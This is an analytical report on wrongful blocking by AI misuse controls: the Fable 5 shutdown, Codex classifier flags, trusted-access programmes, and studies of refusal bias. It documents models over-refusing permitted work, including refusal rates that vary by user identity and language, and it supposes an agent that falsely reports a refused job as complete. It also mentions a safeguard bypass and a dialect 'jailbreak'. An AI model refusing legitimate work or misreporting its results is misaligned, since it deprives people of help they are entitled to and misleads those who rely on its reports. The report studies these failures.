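Identity checks turn away some genuine customers, but a company without them may have to turn away everyone when a rule depends on who its users are. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities, so it withdrew the model from all of them. Cases like this can show how a wrongful block happens and how much damage it does, but not how common such blocks are, because the cases that reach the news or a public forum are not a random sample.

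### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The same day, it released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to only a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

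| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services |

The controls lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available for about three of its first 22 days. Some customers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore the model there "as quickly as possible".

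The partial reopening on 26 June was limited to what the Commerce Department called "certain trusted partners" in its letter (quoted in Fortune, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 that week, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Approving named organisations was much easier than sorting the general public by nationality, because Anthropic already knew who these customers were.

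### Why Anthropic could not separate permitted users

Anthropic says it cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." A location check would not have been enough, because the order barred foreigners living in the United States but not Americans living abroad.

Passing Anthropic's identity check might not have proved what the order required either, because the check accepts driving licences. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that licences in most states don't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them.

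It was also unclear exactly whom the order barred. Anthropic's statement uses "foreign national" without defining it. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* describes the permitted users as verifiable American citizens, and Tech Jack Solutions (2026) counts green-card holders among those barred. But the ordinary US rules on sharing controlled technology with people inside the country treat permanent residents like citizens. If the order followed those rules, a citizenship check would have wrongly blocked green-card holders.

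API access posed a further problem, because Anthropic may know the company that built an app but not the people who use it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

Suppose 300,000 of a service's 1 million users are American. Of the users living in the United States, 280,000 are American and 20,000 are foreign. Half of all the American users have a valid passport. The passport check lets no foreigners through, but it wrongly rejects 10.5% of genuine users, the lowest rate in the General Services Administration's test.

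| Response to the order | Permitted users blocked | Barred users served |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only users located in the United States | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Allow only users who pass a passport check | 165,750 | 0 |
| Withdraw the model from everyone | 300,000 | 0 |

The location check would block only about 7% of permitted users, but the company would break the order 20,000 times. The passport check would comply and still serve 134,250 Americans, but the company would need time to set it up. Withdrawal blocks every permitted user, a false-positive rate of 100%, but it is the only option in the table that complies at once, so Anthropic's decision was reasonable.

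### Speculation about an identity route

Anthropic is unlikely to have added identity checks to its new privacy policy so that it could reopen Fable 5 to users who proved they were American. It announced the checks in April and updated the policy on 8 June, four days before the order. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said the update was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout," according to Gizmodo. Some people expected such a reopening, and Techzine suggested it as a possible motive for the checks.

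The company's help page also shows no sign of such a plan. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares a version of the page from before the order with one from during the shutdown, and the only substantive change is to the instructions for appealing a ban. On 22 June, Tech Jack Solutions corrected an earlier report, which it had been unable to verify, that access had returned on 18 or 19 June. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced any way to regain access based on nationality, and Fable 5 returned for everyone at the same time, when the government lifted the controls.

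### Refunds and losses

Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered prorated refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. This is a weak source for a company's refund terms. If it is right, the deadline fell ten days before the controls ended, so subscribers had to decide without knowing whether the model would come back.

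When Fable 5 returned, subscribers on most paid plans could use it for up to half of their weekly limit until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. TweakTown reported that this gave them fewer included days than Anthropic had first offered. After complaints, Anthropic extended the period to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026).

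Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the losses caused by the shutdown. Anthropic's share prospectus lists it among government actions that could hurt the business, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but the report gives no figure for lost sales. The prospectus's warning of "material revenue losses" is about events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department named the company a supply-chain risk. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the shutdown lowered the chance of Anthropic pricing its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, but that forecast is about investors and doesn't measure users' losses.

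Anthropic's other models stayed online, so the loss to each user depended on how much better Fable 5 was than the next best model for their work. Biologists and security engineers may have lost little, since Fable 5's safeguards were already sending nearly all of their specialist requests to a weaker model. The shutdown mainly hurt people whose work the safeguards allowed, such as programmers with long, difficult tasks. By contrast, most errors at the model layer affect a few specialists.

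Anthropic could still estimate some of the loss from its records. The shutdown affected all users at the same moment for reasons unrelated to their behaviour, so the company could compare people who had used Fable 5 heavily with similar people who had kept to older models. If the heavy users completed fewer tasks or cancelled more subscriptions than the others after 12 June, the difference would be a very rough measure of the loss, because people had only three days to come to rely on the model.

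### How one layer's error became another's

The Fable 5 case began with a missed misuse risk at the model layer. The government responded with an export control, which Anthropic had to apply to user accounts. The accounts contained no reliable record of nationality, so a rule aimed at some users blocked all of them. A false negative at the model layer therefore led to a 100% false-positive rate at the account layer. The combined rates calculated earlier would not have predicted this, because their formulas treat each layer's error rate as independent of the others.

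Anthropic's solution was to train a new safety classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks," but didn't say how much more often. Programmers therefore regained access to the model along with everyone else, but with more false positives than before the order. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier, so some of the increase may have been temporary.

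Whether blocking Americans was an error depends on what the government wanted. In the example with 1 million users, 30% of the people blocked were Americans whom the order permitted. If the government wanted to prevent cyberattacks, and 100 of the million users were planning one, 99.99% of the people blocked were harmless. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests from the Trump administration to pull Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If officials expected the order to take the model off the market, which the report doesn't establish, then none of the blocks was a mistake from their point of view.

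The amount of harm the shutdown prevented is disputed. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout, so if Anthropic is right, anyone could have used it to repeat that work, and blocking Fable 5 would have prevented almost no harm from this technique. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it names the models it tested, which makes its claim easier to check than the government's unpublished concern.

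The government could reply that a gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. That is a serious argument for suspending the model while officials investigate, but a poor one for restricting access by nationality, because such a rule would have cut off a German hospital while letting an American criminal keep access.

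Anthropic objected more broadly that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every developer. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law. Such a process could have reduced the damage here even under the same rule, because a week's notice might have been enough to verify some of the permitted users.

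### Developers' complaints to OpenAI

The cases involving Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, are smaller and more numerous. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), an article on a website about Codex, lists eight complaints about cybersecurity flags that developers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The descriptions of blocked work in their titles include "routine sysadmin/devops work," "normal local repo maintenance" and "authorized defensive local-repo work." One complaint is that GPT-5.6's classifiers made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for people defending networks.

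These are the users' own descriptions, and some of the flags may have been correct under OpenAI's rule, which counts certain dangerous techniques as high-risk whatever the user's purpose. The rule could explain some of the complaints from defenders, but it explains flags on ordinary maintenance less convincingly, if the users described their work accurately.

The article attributes the flags to words such as "token" and "payload," but reports no test of this. The explanation is plausible, because Campbell and colleagues found that older models refused student defenders' requests nearly three times as often when the requests contained attack words. Developers might therefore get fewer flags by avoiding such words, but rewording would not prevent every false flag, because most of the requests refused in that test contained no attack words.

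The article also claims that an update on 9 July 2026 made Codex treat ordinary uploads of code to private storage as data theft. OpenAI confirmed in its notes for a version released four days later that it had rolled back a "prompting regression" in Guardian, the component that reviews Codex's proposed actions. But for the claim about uploads, the article cites only the notes for the faulty version, which OpenAI presumably wrote before anyone had found the fault. Guardian also serves a different purpose from the classifier that flags users for suspected cyber misuse, so its mistakes shouldn't be counted with the eight complaints.

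OpenAI's remedy for security professionals is its trusted access programme, but some can't get in. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher says they passed the identity check but still got a rejection message, which didn't specify whether the problem was their identity or their account. Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted the researcher instantly. OpenAI's customer support said it had no way to escalate the case.

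This looks like a mistake, but a genuine professional can also fail to meet OpenAI's other conditions. Individual applicants need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, and OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, several users say their verification disappeared after working normally. They may have run into a technical fault or a new requirement, and they couldn't have known which from the error message.

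The forum posts are more useful as evidence of how people respond to a block. One user in the second thread cancelled their Codex subscription. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a customer paying £90 a month says ChatGPT regularly flagged them while they were checking their own company's code. After failing verification, they became afraid to ask about security at all in case OpenAI banned their account. Both reactions would lower the number of false positives OpenAI records without any improvement in the safeguards. The second customer also loses help with harmless questions that the classifier might well have allowed.

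Some users never learn that a safeguard has affected them. In February 2026, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and found in its logs that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. The log in *Ask HN* (2026) is better evidence than an impression that answers had got worse, though it doesn't show why the switch happened. According to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI planned to notify users whom its cybersecurity checks had rerouted. Until it did, users had to read their logs to make an informed complaint.

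Users who know about a penalty may still have to guess the reason. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow*, a developer whose account OpenAI suspended suspects that the cause was working remotely on several devices. They had appealed but didn't know the result. If the guess is right, an account check triggered the suspension, not anything they asked the model, and an analyst who counted every Codex complaint as a classifier error would assign this one to the wrong layer of control.

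The number of complaints is almost no guide to the number of people affected. Writing *c* for the number of people who complain, *n* for the share of affected users who notice the problem and *p* for the share of those who post about it:

affected users = *c* / (*n* × *p*)

Eight complaints imply 160 affected users if half of those affected notice and one in ten of those who notice posts, but 80,000 if one in ten notices and one in 1,000 of those posts. Even with a correct estimate, calculating a false-positive rate would require the number of legitimate users who were not affected.

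### Biology cases with an unknown purpose

Forum users at least say what they were trying to do, but Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes five biology cases in which the company could not determine what the activity was for. These cases can't be counted as caught misuse or as false positives, however serious the subject.

Leaving out unclear cases would make an error rate look more certain than it is. Suppose reviewers examine 20 flagged accounts and judge ten to be misuse, five to be harmless and five impossible to classify. Precision is 50% if all five unclear cases were harmless and 75% if all were misuse. A company that dropped the unclear cases would report 67%. Reporting the range would be more honest, and a company could narrow it by asking the users for evidence of their employer or research project, though some harmless users would have none to give.

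### The pause on new releases

A developer can also block legitimate users by not releasing a model. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause applies to the general public regardless of nationality, profession or purpose, so Anthropic avoids the problem it had in June of sorting users.

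Sparing users from false positives would be a weak reason for such a pause. If Anthropic released a new model with imprecise filters, a biologist whose request it blocked could go back to an older model, which is all the biologist has during the pause, and everyone whose requests got through would be better off. The main justification has to be misuse that the present filters would miss. Blocking whole subjects, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5, may not prevent that misuse, because attackers can disguise their requests.

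The pause could easily harm legitimate users more than the filters do. If the present filters would wrongly block 5% of legitimate requests to a new model, then for each legitimate request they would have blocked, the pause also stops 19 that would have gone through. None of these losses will appear in refusal rates, ban totals or appeals, because nobody can send a request to a model that hasn't been released.

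## Who bears the cost of false positives

The person a control blocks often bears only part of the harm. If a model refuses a salaried security analyst's request, the analyst still gets paid that month. But the employer loses some of the analyst's time, the AI company may lose a subscription, and people whose records are on an unpatched server face a risk they don't know about.

### From the blocked user to the final payer

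Four hypothetical cases, one for each layer, show how the cost passes from one party to another. At the chip layer, an American manufacturer wants to sell servers to a hospital group in Brazil, but BIS takes so long over the licence that the group buys from a Chinese supplier instead. The manufacturer loses $2 million in profit. The hospital group pays $500,000 more than planned and recovers the money by charging patients higher fees. The Chinese supplier gains a sale, so the world as a whole loses less than the United States does.

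If a start-up in Nairobi fails a cloud provider's identity check because its founder's passport is worn, and spends two weeks finding another provider, the start-up bears most of the loss. The first provider loses an account, and its remaining customers pay for the checks through its prices. Each legitimate applicant rejected leaves fewer customers to share the fixed cost of running the checks.

If an AI company bans a freelance programmer by mistake, the programmer loses income. A salaried analyst's employer would absorb that loss, but the freelancer has no employer. The freelancer's client gets a website late, and the AI company loses the subscription and pays staff to handle the appeal.

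A model might refuse when a water utility's automated agent asks it to analyse malware. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may fail silently and report the job as complete. If an attacker got in a month later, the utility's customers would pay for the repairs, and probably nobody would connect the bill with the refusal.

The company that sets the classifier's threshold bears only some of these costs. If a wrongful refusal costs the user $5 and the public $20, but costs the company 10 cents because few users cancel, the company has little financial reason to avoid it. That alone would lead to too much blocking, but the company also doesn't pay for most of the harm from misuse it lets through, so its financial incentives could make the threshold either too strict or too lenient.

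### Refusals by user group

Researchers can test whether a model treats groups of users differently by sending it the same request many times and changing only what it learns about the user. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) did this by asking two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others didn't describe the user but gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

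Qwen never refused. With Gemma, describing the user as Black raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with describing him as White, and describing him as Singaporean lowered it by 1.8 points. Almost all of these were "soft" refusals, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. The shares below are calculated from Haq and Saldías's counts, with about 2,200 responses for each version:

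| What the model learned about the user | Soft refusals | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated to be Black | 630 | 29% |
| Stated to be White or Singaporean (average) | 424 | 19% |
| African American English, no description | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no description | 95 | 4% |
| Singaporean English, no description | 16 | 1% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that gets past the model's safety training. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation for most of the effect: the dialect versions left out the description of the user. Standard English without a description did slightly better than African American English. The soft refusals may also have little to do with safety, since a reply requesting the full prompt may just mean that the model couldn't interpret a sentence fragment. Only 38 responses were outright refusals, and the version with a White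 user had the most, at 15. The study is good evidence that a stated identity can make a model less helpful, but weak evidence about misuse controls.

It followed work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who added short biographies to multiple-choice questions. According to Haq and Saldías, three models that are now old (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) all withheld information more often from users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States.

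Stating a professional setting can also make refusals more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court could run on its own machines on harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Adding a line that placed the request in a supreme court raised Llama 3.1 8B's average refusal rate across five topics from 17% to 46% in French and from 16% to 52% in German, with 200 prompts per topic in each language. Gemma 4's rate rose by only a few points on most topics, and Qwen 3's stayed near zero. Unlike the student defenders' requests, these prompts were identical apart from the added line, so the line must have caused the increase.

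Differences between languages can be larger still. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power from one party to another. One model refused 86% of requests in Swahili and 8% in English, and another refused 48% in Swahili and 18% in English. *PowerBench* leaves both models' Swahili results out of its main analysis because the output was unusable. That is reasonable in a study of political bias, but a Swahili speaker gets no help whether the model refuses because of what the request says or because it can't handle the language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models about Swiss referendums. When the questions came with more context, Grok refused 50–73% of them in French and 22–27% in German. Declining to take sides in a referendum may be deliberate policy, but there is no good reason for that policy to vary by language.

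Which model someone uses may matter more than which group they belong to. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) added social and demographic personas to prompts. On a task about judging offensive language, false refusals averaged 14.7% but ranged from 0% to 87% between models. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) instead varied the group that a request was about, and found consistently low refusal rates for requests about Americans, Canadians and the French, and high ones for requests about Mexicans. None of these experiments measures how the separate classifiers on current commercial services treat different groups of users.

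### How trusted access works

Trusted access programmes require users to prove what they claim about themselves. OpenAI began one for cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer or from someone planning an attack.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how answers changed with the level of access. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declined to write a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, while the version for verified users provided the code. That version declined a follow-up request to try the code on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, accepted that request. At the time, OpenAI's safeguards still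 blocked verified users from stealing credentials, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems.

In August, when many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate safety classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. Members verify their identity, secure their accounts, sign legal statements and accept monitoring. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced security requests that each version completed:

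| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests, because the model itself refused nearly all of them. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, so most new members probably gain little on this kind of work. They may gain a lot on ordinary tasks such as malware analysis, which this test was not designed to measure.

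Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. In Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company says its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work." The programme has had three tiers since October, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
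| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work allowed | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Main evidence | Identity, description of work, basic security controls | Also proof of expertise, background checks, company-controlled devices | Also authority to test such systems and a need the lower tiers can't meet |
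| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for permitted work. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it does not help researchers in other fields, such as virology.

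Approval can also lapse through a clerical error. If an organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Adding one user too many by mistake could therefore interrupt the work of 75 legitimate users during an incident.

### Admissions, rejections and waiting times

In April 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* described an expansion of OpenAI's programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By September, the programme covered "thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces", according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the size of its verification programme. By June, it had given more than 200 companies and governments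 access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Neither company seems to publish how many applicants it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate a false-positive rate for admission. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly." Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. If Anthropic published how many succeed the second time, outsiders could roughly estimate how many rejections were mistaken, although some of those applicants will have provided better evidence.

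The only evidence on waiting times is targets and anecdotes. Anthropic promised a decision within two business days on an earlier page and within seven in an October version of *Cyber Verification Program*, and its current targets depend on the tier. The German blogger van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes a classifier interrupting a programming session and passing it to a weaker model. He applied and got access the same day. AppSec Santa (2026), a security site whose author also applied, called the first group of members "still tiny" in May. People who get access quickly have more reason to blog about it, so these accounts don't show what a typical applicant experiences.

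### Whom verification favours

The developers have a good case for verification. When a defender and an attacker send the same words, checking who is asking adds information that a classifier lacks. The public can also benefit when only a few organisations have access, because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who runs it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its restricted models, helped uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of the flaws the software's owners have fixed, or what excluded researchers would have found.

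The main objection to verification is that it measures how established someone is, which is only loosely related to how trustworthy they are. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Such lobbying is easier for a company with a government affairs office. OpenAI announced in September that it approves every verified American government body for Daybreak Blue and charges eligible ones half price for usage. Other organisations fill in a detailed application, and OpenAI warns in *Request Daybreak Access* that incomplete answers may delay or prevent admission.

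The advantage of being established is clearest in Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access. A security firm can qualify with one recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A firm with neither a recent credit nor a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent client work. An individual can't apply, even one who found the same flaw that would qualify a firm. Anthropic excludes individuals because it requires background checks and company-controlled devices at this tier, and one person working from a personal laptop is an easier target for theft.

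Some applicants could be turned down because of where they work. Anthropic says it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. An honest researcher under an authoritarian government may pose that risk and can't remove it by submitting documents. Rejecting this researcher is an error against the purpose if the aim is to stop people who intend harm, but may not be if the aim is to keep the capability from that government.

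Both companies have tried to reach smaller defenders. An individual can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID, a phone and a cheap paid plan. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for groups such as water utilities, community banks and volunteer software maintainers. The money goes to the United States first, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* guarantees neither eligibility nor a timeline. The objection is therefore fairly weak for everyday defensive work but strong for advanced work, where a lone researcher has no way to get access from Anthropic.

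Verification could also make access worse for unverified users. Once most security professionals have an exemption, the people best able to explain a classifier's mistakes stop running into them, so the company gets fewer useful complaints. No one has shown that this risk has materialized, and Anthropic says it is still working to reduce false positives for secure coding.

### When several layers block the same people

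The same cause can produce errors at different layers. Anthropic uses the same identity verification for flagged accounts and for its cyber programme, so a person whose only document is a temporary paper ID fails both. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, so switching companies may not help, although one researcher whom OpenAI rejected got into Anthropic's programme. A person's country of residence can lead to a location block, a failed cloud check and a rejected application. One identity product in the General Services Administration's test rejected people with the darkest skin more often, so some groups may face higher error rates wherever providers use that product.

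In this hypothetical example, a security team at a large American firm and an independent researcher abroad each want to confirm a flaw in widely used software. Both are legitimate. Each rate is the share of such users who are stopped at that stage after passing the earlier ones:

| Stage | American firm's team | Independent researcher abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity check | 0% | 10% |
| Account ban | 0.1% | 3% |
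| Trusted access application | 5% | 40% |
| Refusal of the crucial request | 5% | 20% |
| Stopped at any stage | 9.8% | 58.1% |

The firm's rate for the first stage is zero because the Commerce Department's proposal would not require checks on American customers. If a service has 900 users like the firm's staff and 100 like the researcher, the controls stop 14.7% of them. The researchers make up 10% of the users but 40% of those stopped. Making the application process equally accurate for both groups would reduce the researcher's total rate only to about 34%, because the other stages would still stop the researcher more often than the firm.

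The time spent on paperwork per person differs even when the firm and the researcher both succeed. If the firm spends 40 hours on an application that covers 75 people, that is 32 minutes per person. A researcher who spends ten hours on an application for one person spends about 19 times as long.

When different controls wrongly block the same people, fewer people are affected in total, but each of them loses more. A user rejected by one provider can usually find another and lose only a few hours, but one rejected by every provider may have to drop the project. Two sets of controls with the same combined false-positive rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

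### Switching to other suppliers

Blocked users have alternatives, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. In June, security leaders protesting the shutdown of Fable 5 wrote that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could reproduce the capability that had worried the government, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). This is evidence that substitutes exist, but it doesn't show that many people switched to them.

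The security investor Phil Venables told Axios that companies without access to Mythos could find plenty of flaws with GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini. Blocked users may therefore mostly switch to other American models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) also describes the security company Aisle, which combines commercial models with open ones that it trains further. Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. The gap may partly reflect differences in search effort, and Aisle has expertise that most blocked users lack.

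Nobody appears to have measured how many users leave because of a wrongful block, or where they go. The closest evidence comes from chip controls, where some exporters told the US-China Business Council that they had lost sales to Chinese competitors.

An AI company could use its own records to estimate how many users leave because of a block. Requests that score just above a classifier's threshold are almost the same as those just below it, but only the ones above are blocked. If 4% of users just above the threshold cancel within a month and 3% of those just below do, the block probably caused about one cancellation per 100 blocked users. The company would still need to ask those who left what they use now.

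Switching can also weaken the control. An AI company can warn or ban a customer whose behaviour becomes dangerous, but it cannot see how someone uses an open model on their own computer.
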